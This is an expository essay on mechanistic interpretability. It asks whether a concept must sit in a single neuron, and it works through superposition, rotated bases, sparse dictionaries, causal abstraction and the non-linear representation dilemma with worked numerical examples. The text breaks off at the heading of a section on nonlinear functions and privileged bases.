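# Must a Feature Be a Single Unit? Distributed Concepts and the Choice of Basis in Neural Network Interpretability

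## Features, units and bases

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and researchers search these numbers for concepts, such as that a noun is plural, a line has just ended, or a text is in French. In the simplest arrangement, each concept would have its own neuron. One neuron's value would be high for plural nouns and low otherwise, for example, and a researcher could interpret the whole model by examining its neurons one at a time.

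Trained networks only sometimes work like this. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a language model that responds to clause and sentence boundaries through a pattern across 21 units, none of which reproduces the response alone. It is unclear whether "clause boundary" is something the model has or something a researcher has assembled from 21 other things, and the answer might depend on how the researcher divided the layer into units. A unit here is one element of whatever list of parts the researcher chooses to analyse. A feature, in the broadest of several competing senses, is whatever inside the model carries a concept and takes part in the model's computation. That definition leaves open whether a feature has to be a single unit.

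### Activations as vectors

A network processes its input in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, with one number per neuron. Suppose a layer has three neurons and its activations for some input are (2, 1, 0). This list is a vector, a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Real layers have thousands of axes, but the arithmetic is the same. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, writes each neuron as a vector with a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. These vectors are all at right angles to one another.

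A direction is an arrow in this space, given by a weight for each neuron. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the first neuron a weight of 0.6, the second 0.8 and the third 0. The dot product measures how far an activation vector points along a direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so for the activation vector (2, 1, 0) it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2. If the direction stands for "plural", then "plural" has strength 2 on this input. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest, so reading one neuron is a special case of the same calculation.

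To write a concept into the layer, the network adds the concept's direction to the vector, scaled by the concept's strength. When several concepts are present, their scaled directions add up. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation of this form linear. Linearity is an assumption, though a well-supported one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since some concepts seem to need several dimensions or to lie along curves.

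A basis is the set of axes used to describe a layer's activations. The native basis has one axis per neuron, but a researcher can rotate the axes. Rotation changes the activations' coordinates but preserves all lengths, angles and dot products. In a suitably rotated basis, the "plural" direction, which was a mixture of two neurons, becomes a single axis. Whether one unit carries a concept about as well as the whole layer does can therefore depend on the basis. Some bases deserve more attention than others because the architecture or the training treats them differently from their rotations. Researchers call these bases privileged.

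### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. This vector starts out as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token. Each layer then contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the running vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it, the residual stream after layer i is

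rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention block and mᵢ the output of the MLP. The vector at the end of the model is therefore the embedding plus everything that any block has added on the way.

Leaving aside a rescaling step, the MLP does its work in three stages:

- it multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix that expands it, often to four times its length;
- it applies a nonlinear function to each number in the longer list separately, for example the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone;
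- it multiplies the result by a second matrix, which brings the list back to the length of the residual stream.

The second stage produces the MLP activations, one per neuron, and the third produces the MLP outputs. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, describe each neuron as a pattern detector with its own output vector. The first matrix holds the pattern. The activation measures how strongly the input matches that pattern and scales the neuron's output vector, which is then added to the MLP output.

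An MLP's activations are easy to confuse with its outputs. Suppose a model has a residual stream with 1,000 coordinates and an MLP with 4,000 neurons. Each coordinate of the MLP's output is a weighted sum of all 4,000 activations, so it does not correspond to any single neuron. The nonlinear function acts on the activations one coordinate at a time, which is a reason to expect those axes to be meaningful. Nothing comparable acts on the coordinates of the output. Newer designs, such as the one in Meta's Llama 3, multiply two expanded lists together at the second stage, but they also do so coordinate by coordinate, so the same distinction applies.

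Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of neurons with other kinds of unit used the MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues typically use "neuron" more strictly, only for the axes of a privileged basis, so a poor result for "the neuron basis" may be about values they would not call neurons.

### Local and distributed codes

The question of whether a concept is represented by one unit or many is much older than the transformer. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when it uses one computing element for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many elements, and each element helps represent many things. No single element is enough to identify the thing represented. Ten neurons that each fully encode "plural" and nothing else are therefore redundant rather than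 distributed, because any one of them is enough to represent the concept and none helps represent other concepts.

The 1986 chapter argues that distributed codes have the advantage, among others, of generalising without extra machinery. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern overlaps with it, the same adjustment also changes the network's output for gorillas. With one unit per animal, nothing carries over unless the designer adds a separate mechanism. However, overlap causes harmful interference when the two things are unrelated. Hinton and colleagues also granted that a local unit gives the theorist a convenient "handle" to point at and name, though they doubted that understanding gained this way was always real.

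They thought different modules would handle different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They also described each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of the item. Whether a representation is distributed therefore depends on the concept. A chimpanzee is represented by a pattern over many units, but one of its microfeatures, such as having fur, could have its own unit. The same layer would then be distributed with respect to chimpanzees and local with respect to fur.

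### Three meanings of "distributed"

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, separates three arrangements that all go by this name: a rotated local code, composition and superposition.

Two concepts and two coordinates are enough to illustrate a rotated local code. Suppose "red" lies along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so that each concept has its own coordinate. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves "red" to (0.71, 0.71) and "square" to (−0.71, 0.71). A red circle then gives (0.71, 0.71), with both coordinates active. A red square gives roughly (0, 1.42), so the first coordinate is zero although both concepts are present. Neither coordinate tracks either concept, but a dot product with each of the two directions recovers both exactly. Olah calls this case trivial and sets it aside because the geometry has not changed. It is less trivial for anyone who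 inspects coordinates one at a time, because every coordinate would mislead them until the axes were rotated back.

To illustrate composition, Olah borrows an example from Thorpe (1989) in which neurons represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a fully local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A compositional code needs only eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. It represents a green square with two neurons, although "green" and "square" each have their own. But it doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape, so unlike the local code, it can't distinguish a red circle shown with a blue square from a red square shown with a blue circle. Both scenes switch on the same four neurons.

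In the sixteen-neuron code, adding up the four neurons for red things gives a perfect read-out of "red". But Olah thinks it would be wrong to say this code has a "red" feature, because its neurons represent combinations such as "red circle". Finding a concept with a dot product is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the concept as a single feature.

Superposition is the storing of more concepts than a layer has dimensions. The smallest symmetrical example puts three concepts into two dimensions at 120 degrees to each other:

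- A lies along (1, 0);
- B lies along (−0.5, 0.87);
- C lies along (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. If only A is present, at strength 1, the vector is (1, 0), and the read-outs for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so the recovery is perfect. If A and B are both present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and each of them reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when none is present. Elhage and colleagues analyse this interference, in which one concept disturbs another's read-out. It does little harm only when concepts are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Interference can be smaller in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles. But turning the axes cannot undo superposition,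 because two dimensions have only two perpendicular axes, too few for three concepts.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. A set of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible states. If concepts can occur in any combination, m neurons can hold only m of them. If the items never occur together, each can have its own state, and four neurons are enough to label all sixteen coloured shapes. However, a weighted sum of the neurons can then no longer pick out most of the colours or shapes. Sparse concepts allow an arrangement in between, where colours share one group of neurons and shapes another, so that "green" is the sum of neurons A and B and "square" the sum of D and E. In this arrangement, neither the colour nor the coloured object has a single unit of its own.

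### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the behaviour tied to each concept. If a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways, so finding one does not prove superposition.

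Rotation alone can make a single coordinate respond to several concepts. In the 45-degree example, both coordinates respond to "red" and to "square", even though there are only two concepts in two dimensions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes this point and adds that mixed coordinates should be expected wherever no basis is privileged, because aligning features with the axes then has no benefit.

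Accidents of training can also lead one neuron to represent two concepts, even when the network has at least as many neurons as concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks. The random starting weights may happen to push two concepts towards the same neuron, and either noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there.

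A neuron may also seem to fire on unrelated inputs because the observer has no word for the concept it tracks. Barez and colleagues treat a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have a natural human description.

Better evidence for superposition would be a count of the concepts that can be recovered from a layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires that the concepts' directions are not all at right angles and that a stated decoding procedure can recover the concepts. If the procedure recovers more concepts than the layer has dimensions, then the layer really does represent more concepts than dimensions. A list of neuron labels gives neither the number of recoverable concepts nor the angles between their directions.

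Superposition does not imply a distributed code. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that one neuron can represent several concepts that no other neuron represents. A layer of such neurons could represent more concepts than it has neurons without spreading any concept over several units.

### Learned dictionaries, transcoders and ablation

When concepts outnumber axes, no rotation can give each concept its own coordinate, so a researcher who wants one unit per concept needs a longer list of units, which a learned dictionary can supply. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h as a sum of dictionary directions, each scaled by its entry in z. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|, where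 ĥ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the penalty on active entries. A larger λ generally gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. For the three concepts at 120 degrees, the ideal dictionary has three directions in two dimensions. A concept spread over many neurons may therefore have a single unit in the dictionary, but the researcher fits the dictionary after the model is trained, and it rebuilds the activations only approximately. Barez and colleagues also point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not prove that superposition is present.

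A transcoder applies the same technique to a computation instead of a set of activations. It learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through a long list with few active entries. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), each entry has two vectors: an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the entry responds to the input, and a decoder vector, which the entry adds to the output in proportion to that response. A neuron also has an input pattern and an output vector, so transcoder entries can be compared directly with neurons. Transcoders can be very wide. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which imitate the MLPs of the Qwen-3 language models, have 163,840 entries each. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

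A neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry can carry information that the model never uses. Researchers usually test whether the model uses it by ablation. They set the unit, the direction or a whole block to zero, or to its average over a dataset, then run the model again and measure how much its predictions change.

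## What would make a distributed concept a real feature

Oskin's language model clearly responds to clause boundaries, but no single unit in it reproduces that response. It is hard to decide whether the model has a "clause boundary" feature, partly because "feature" has two senses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers separate these by distinguishing the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state or signal that carries information and acts on other parts of the system, and the content is what the vehicle is about.

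Written words work in the same way. The letters c, a and t together form a vehicle whose content is cats, but the individual letters don't stand for parts of a cat. "Clause boundary" is likewise a single content, but its vehicle may involve one neuron or many. Two researchers can agree that a model represents clause boundaries and still disagree about what the vehicle is.

### Rival definitions

The narrowest definition of a feature requires a single neuron to carry the concept. It assumes that the network encodes information along the axes of its neurons, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the privileged bases hypothesis in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their formal version also allows a group of neurons to carry a concept, as long as the groups for different concepts do not overlap. "Clause boundary" doesn't meet the one-neuron definition, and it could meet the looser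 one only if no other concept needed any of its 21 units.

A broader definition also counts directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of a layer's activations, or of some redescription of them. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. "Clause boundary" qualifies if a weighted sum of the 21 units tracks it. But every random direction also qualifies, which Joshi and colleagues accept. They treat whether a feature means anything as a separate empirical question.

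Many researchers use "feature" to mean an entry in a learned dictionary, so a concept spread over 21 neurons may still correspond to a single unit in that dictionary. Joshi and colleagues warn that training a sparse autoencoder does not show that its description of the data is the only one. Training with other settings can produce finer or coarser entries.

Other definitions don't require a feature to be linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences are encoded along the same line. Because position is encoded by magnitude rather than direction,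 no rotation gives "third position" its own axis.

Regions of activation space are another candidate. Suppose a unit in the next layer switches on when a weighted sum of the current layer's activations passes a threshold. The threshold divides the space in two along a flat surface, and several such units divide it into flat-sided cells, or polytopes. All the points in one cell switch on the same units. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposed that polytopes in a hidden layer's space carry content and argued that this accounts for misclassification. On this view, a region would carry a concept such as "clause boundary", rather than a neuron or direction.

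Geiger and colleagues start from the computation instead. They take a hypothetical algorithm with named variables and look for parts of the network that play the same causal roles. This is the theory of causal abstraction. One of their examples is a task with four inputs. The algorithm checks whether the first two are the same, checks whether the last two are the same, and then checks whether the two answers agree. They also write out a small network by hand in which two neurons handle the first pair:

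- one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂);
- the other computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

With inputs of 0 or 1, both neurons are at zero when the inputs match. But the first neuron is also at zero when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and the second is at zero in the opposite case, so only the two together fully encode "same". Under causal abstraction, the pair is a good vehicle because a researcher can set it to "same" or "different" and get the effect expected from the algorithm, without disturbing the neurons for the other pair of inputs. Whether a vehicle is good depends on its role and on whether a researcher can change one variable without changing the others, regardless of how many units are involved.

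### The case for requiring single units

The best argument for single units is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Consider a layer with two neurons and the direction (0.71, 0.71). Before the ReLU, the vectors (0, 0) and (1, −1) both have a value of zero along this direction. The ReLU leaves the first vector unchanged and turns the second into (1, 0), which has a value of 0.71. The value along the direction before the ReLU therefore does not determine the value after it. A single neuron's input to the ReLU does determine its output, regardless of the other neurons' values. This makes the neurons more natural parts of this step than their rotations.

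Neurons also have the advantage that the architecture fixes them before the researcher examines the model. A direction or a dictionary entry, however, usually comes from a search, and searching a large space tends to turn up something that looks like a feature. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automatic methods for describing features scored well even on random structure.

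The last argument is that some restriction is necessary, and "one unit" is a clear one. A layer with thousands of neurons allows an enormous number of weighted sums, many of which will correlate with some concept. For example, Olah read out "red" from four neurons but declined to count the result as a feature. A researcher who counts everything decodable as a feature has no grounds for excluding such cases.

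### The case against

Later parts of the network begin by multiplying the activation vector by a matrix, so each unit in them receives a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Suppose a unit has weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the current activations are (2, 1, 0), which gives it an input of 2. Raising the first neuron by 1 increases that input to 2.6, and raising the second by 1 instead increases it to 2.8. Moving the vector by the same distance along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) increases it to 3, so the direction is a more effective cause of this unit's input than either neuron.

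This also weakens the argument that only neurons exist independently of the researcher. Training also sets the next layer's weights, and these define directions in the current layer's activations. But each unit in the next layer has its own direction, so there are many of them, and none is guaranteed to match a concept. The nonlinearity argument applies to the MLP activations but not to the residual stream, so requiring features to be single coordinates would be arbitrary there.

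The worry about decodability shows that a definition of a feature needs a restriction, but the restriction could concern how the network uses the information rather than how many units hold it. Olah's "red" read-out is suspect because nothing suggests that the network computes with redness as such. If a later layer used the sum of the four neurons, their number would be a poor reason to dismiss the sum as a feature.

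### The dispute over grandmother cells

Psychologists had a version of this argument long before large language models. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that stands for one familiar person or thing, and models with such units are called localist. Page (2000), in *Connectionist Modelling in Psychology*, defended localist models against the fully distributed models that dominated the field by then. He counted a model as localist if it had localist units, even if it also used distributed codes. For example, a localist model could represent a word across many letter units and also have one unit for the whole word.

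In *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells*, Bowers (2009) argued that localist models better explain recordings from single neurons in the brain, some of which respond to remarkably few things. Critics had objected that even selective neurons usually respond to more than one thing. Bowers replied that they misunderstood localist models, in which a unit for one word also becomes somewhat active for similar words but still stands for only one.

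Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, answered that Bowers viewed distributed codes too narrowly, since they can also include highly selective neurons. Their main objection was that localists have trouble specifying which things a unit represents. If a unit responds to several words but stands for only one, something other than its responses must determine which one. Part of this dispute is easier to resolve in artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit on as many inputs as they like. But the objection applies equally to a label that someone gives an artificial neuron after looking at its strongest responses.

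Smolensky (1986), in *Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models*, had already described the distributed view geometrically, treating patterns of activity as an alternative set of axes. In a linear network, the laws have the same form whether they are written in terms of patterns or units, so neither description is more basic. A nonlinearity breaks this equivalence, as the ReLU example illustrates. Smolensky's analysis therefore supports both camps, depending on the step of the computation.

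### Information, use and error

A compromise is to accept a distributed code as real if it meets the standards philosophers apply to representations in general. Harding (2023) turned such standards into tests for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding proposes that a layer's activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property.

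The test for information uses a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict the property from the activations. Take the property of having a singular or plural subject. Writing Z for the property and h for the activations, the information that they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average error puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, so a probe that does well on new inputs shows that the information is there. Rotating the axes changes nothing here. The shared information stays the same, and a linear probe can rotate its weights to match.

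To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher alters the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, then checks whether the model's output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the alteration to make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers less certain. She suggests that plausible probes are linear and no larger than necessary, unless there is reason to think otherwise. The alteration must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Otherwise, a researcher might damage the model's representation of sentence structure and wrongly conclude that the model was using grammatical number.

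Removing the concept must also worsen the specific predictions that depend on it. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing number information changes both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its predictions may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural.

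The test for error checks whether changing the activations improves the model's output. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. BERT may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this by shifting the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

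A distributed code can pass all three tests, since none of them requires a particular number of units. Their main limitation here is that they don't show which direction, group or region in a layer represents grammatical number. Harding treats the whole pattern of activations across the task's inputs as the vehicle of representation, so passing the tests shows only that the layer represents it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful in explanations. The paper also leaves out the error criterion because, it argues, representing or misrepresenting something explains nothing by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out requirements for belief, likewise finds a separate error criterion redundant for its purposes.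 The use criterion has fared better. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that conveniently formatted information in one brain area may not count as a representation if it never reaches other parts of the system, because it would then have no role in producing behaviour.

Whether a network counts as making an error depends on which decoder or algorithm a researcher uses to interpret it. *Use and usability* points out that if usable information means only what a linear decoder can extract, then even the best such decoder makes mistakes, and these can count as misrepresentations. Geiger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering algorithms. Suppose a network performs the matching task correctly except for one pair of different inputs, which it treats as the same. A researcher would naturally say that the network misrepresents that pair, but it also perfectly implements a slightly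 more complicated algorithm that includes the exception, and relative to that algorithm it makes no mistake. The researcher can call the result an error only by preferring the simpler algorithm, even though it fits the network less well.

### When everything implements everything

These choices matter because, without some restriction, almost any claim about a network's internal variables would be true. Putnam and Searle raised a version of this problem for physical systems in general. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, a suitable mapping always exists, so it becomes trivial to say that a system performs a given computation.

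Geiger and colleagues show how the problem arises even in a tiny circuit. The circuit performs the matching task by computing the final answer from all four inputs in one step. It also has a variable that records whether the first pair match, but no other variable depends on it. Most people would deny that the circuit works by comparing the two pairs and then comparing the results. Yet a reversible redescription of its variables produces exactly that algorithm. Under this redescription, however, "setting" the first comparison means replacing the function that computes the final answer, not just changing a stored value.

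Sutter and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for neural networks. They assume that a network solves the task and is large enough to fit the algorithm, that each input leaves a distinct state in every layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer. Under these assumptions, if researchers may use any reversible map to redescribe the layers, the network implements any algorithm for the task. Roughly, a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the hidden state and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. When a researcher changes that variable, the reverse map can supply a hidden state that leads to the desired output, so the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

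Their experiments suggest that this is more than a theoretical possibility. They take the value of a candidate variable from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. On the matching task, which has a yes-or-no answer, they compared three kinds of map for a small network with 16 neurons per layer:

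- a map that leaves the neurons as they are, which generally did worst;
- linear maps, which located the "same" variables in the early layers but did much worse in the third;
- nonlinear maps, which reached near-perfect accuracy in every layer.

The most complex nonlinear maps also exceeded 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

The results for language models were starker. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. Nonlinear maps aligned a simple algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every step, including before training. Linear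 maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly only with the fully trained model.

High accuracy on a swap test is therefore not enough to show that a network has the variable in question. Requiring the map to be linear does exclude the random models, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy once that requirement is dropped. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Some concepts may be represented nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss them.

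Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it is a disaster. They grant that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, though they insist that few of them explain anything. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs that were not used to find that explanation. For instance, a general procedure for checking whether a price lies between two numbers should still work when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables identified with linear maps helped to predict behaviour on such variants. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee success on new inputs, because the map it constructs is an extreme case of overfitting.

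Geiger and colleagues also note that the required maps were hard to learn in practice, but this is weaker reassurance. In the matching experiments, the nonlinear maps failed for only one of the three algorithms, the one that copies the first input, and Sutter and colleagues attribute that failure to maps that were too small. Prediction on new inputs is the better safeguard. Linearity also has some independent support, since later layers begin with weighted sums. This is a reason to try linear vehicles first, but it doesn't prove there are no others.

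### Recognising the same vehicle twice

Even if a candidate passes all of these tests in one network, it might still be unclear exactly what the researcher has found. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace raises this difficulty for neuroscience, arguing that nobody has said what makes two patterns of activity the same. Mace is objecting to some philosophers' view that talk of content is only a convenient way of speaking, while the vehicles are real because scientists can find the same pattern again at other times, with other tools and in other brains. If a neuron fires in response to a shape, the vehicle could be the individual spikes, their timing or the average rate. For a group of neurons, it could be which cells are active, how they connect or where they send their signals.

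Neuroscientists manage in practice by coarse-graining. They average, smooth and ignore variation until the patterns match, much as readers treat "cat" and "CAT" as the same word. Adapting four conditions that Shea (2007) set out for connectionist networks, Mace suggests that a type of vehicle should:

- identify a property of the mechanism by which it performs its role in the task;
- abstract from particular patterns of activation;
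- allow researchers to find it again in other systems that perform the same role;
- help to explain how the system manages the task.

Mace thinks this justifies the practice but not the claim that the vehicles are real, because coarse-graining may group patterns that the brain treats differently or discard details that matter.

A researcher can read every activation in an artificial network exactly and repeat the same run, so imprecise instruments are not part of the problem. But it is still unclear what counts as the same unit or direction in two different networks. If the same architecture is trained twice from different random weights, neuron 300 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 300 in the other, and the same is true of directions. A researcher can match units or directions across the networks only by what activates them and what they do, so single units have no special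 advantage here over distributed patterns.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The weak form of the feature hypothesis is only that networks represent many concepts as directions. Geiger and colleagues list examples from arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, among others. Much work on learned dictionaries suggests the strong feature hypothesis, which is that everything a network computes with is such a direction, and that a person can understand the meaning of each direction in isolation. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely, and a researcher could check its safety by going through the list.

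The examples do not establish the strong form, because some concepts may have no direction even if many do, and researchers naturally report the ones they can find. The demand for a separate meaning is also doubtful. A program may use a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the input, and someone who looked only at the inputs that made it high would struggle to say what it was.

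Some knowledge may also have no representation of its own. In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a critic's complaint that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and helped predict the program's moves, but no part of the program stated such a rule. The tendency came from many other parts working together. If a language model has tendencies like this, a complete catalogue of its features could omit them. In a distributed code, by contrast, a pattern carries the concept at some identifiable point in the computation.

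### Features that do not fit into one dictionary

Even if every feature is a direction that a dot product can read, the features need not add up to the activation vector. Suppose a layer represents "sweet" along (1, 0), "sour" along (0, 1), and lemonade as the vector (0.71, 0.71). One later circuit reads the "sweet" direction, perhaps to predict words about sugar, and another reads the "sour" direction. Each gets 0.71. A third circuit reads along (0.71, 0.71) to retrieve facts about lemonade and gets 1. The model uses all three numbers. But if a researcher tries to rebuild the vector by multiplying each direction by its read-out and adding the results, the total is (1.42, 1.42), twice the true vector, because the sum counts lemonade once as a drink and once as a combination of tastes.

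The same problem could arise in a larger layer that represents fifty properties and a thousand foods, with the food directions far enough apart that each can be read with little interference. Describing the layer in terms of foods gives a simple account of the circuits that store facts about each food, but it connects the sweetness circuit to hundreds of foods. A description in terms of properties makes the sweetness circuit simple and the food circuits complicated. A dictionary can include all 1,050 directions, but if each were scaled by the value that the circuits read, they would not sum to the layer's activation vector.

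Such a model represents lemonade only through the properties that make it up, so it could not represent a lemonade without sweetness as distinct from some other sour drink. This is some reason to doubt that it has a real "lemonade" feature. But the lemonade circuit still responds to that particular combination of properties, and leaving the combination out of an account of the model would make the circuit harder to understand. A missing dictionary entry is therefore weak evidence against a feature, just as a missing neuron is.

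Williams and colleagues object more broadly to the assumption that a network has one true decomposition that better methods will eventually uncover. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without supposing that one of these levels is the real one. A component at one level, such as a firing neuron, has its own mechanism at the level below. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, which means using several overlapping models for different purposes and judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A dictionary that is useful for detecting deception might be a poor guide to how the model generalises.

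Under pluralism, several decompositions of a network may be good while most are useless. For example, the nonlinear maps fitted to randomly initialised models gave perfect control in the swap test, but they could not have revealed how those models solved the task, because the models did not solve it.

### What experiments can check

Joshi and colleagues offer a way to match claims to evidence, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

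For a concept with no single-unit home, the arguments above translate into tests that do not assume an answer about the number of units:

- A decoder should recover the concept from the proposed vehicle on new inputs. Comparing it with the best single unit and with the whole layer shows how distributed the code is.
- Removing the vehicle should impair the behaviour that depends on the concept, in the expected way, and leave other behaviour largely intact.
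- Setting the vehicle to a different value should change the output as the concept predicts. Where the model has made a mistake about the concept, correcting the value should improve the output.
- The same procedure should fail on a randomly initialised network and on random directions. Otherwise its success may be due to the researcher's search.
- The vehicle should predict behaviour on kinds of input that played no part in finding it, and a vehicle with the same role should turn up when the network is trained again.

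The five tests apply equally to a single neuron and to a pattern over 21 units, and a distributed pattern can pass all of them. A neuron that correlates perfectly with clause boundaries still fails the second test if it has no effect on later computation.

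## Rotating the axes in theory and in experiments

A concept may not match any single unit simply because the researcher is using the wrong axes, as with the rotated "red" and "square" code. Rotating the axes changes only the description of the activations, but some axes may still be better than others, depending on what the network does with the activations. The answer differs between parts of the same transformer.

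### Rotations that change nothing

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the activations h, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂ to get its output, with no nonlinear function in between. A rotation is also a matrix, R. Its transpose Rᵀ, which swaps R's rows and columns, reverses the rotation, so RᵀR leaves every vector unchanged. Now replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ. The activations become Rh, and the output is

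(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x = W₂(RᵀR)W₁x = W₂W₁x

This equals the original output for every input, so the two networks behave identically, even though all their intermediate values may differ. Since there are infinitely many rotations, there are infinitely many versions of this network, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer the axes of any one of them.

The residual stream is close to this case. Every block reads from it through a matrix and adds to it through another matrix. If R rotates the token embeddings and everything that the blocks write, the running sum becomes

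Rrᵢ = Rrᵢ₋₁ + Raᵢ + Rmᵢ

and each block can undo the rotation by including Rᵀ in the matrix through which it reads. The rescaling step before each block complicates this slightly. Some versions subtract the average of all the coordinates or multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor, and both operations refer to particular axes. However, both are linear, so they can move into the neighbouring matrices. What remains is a division by the vector's length, which rotation preserves. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, therefore start from the expectation that a residual-stream coordinate is no more likely to encode information than a random direction. They go on to report that trained models do not behave this way.

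### How a nonlinear function privileges a basis

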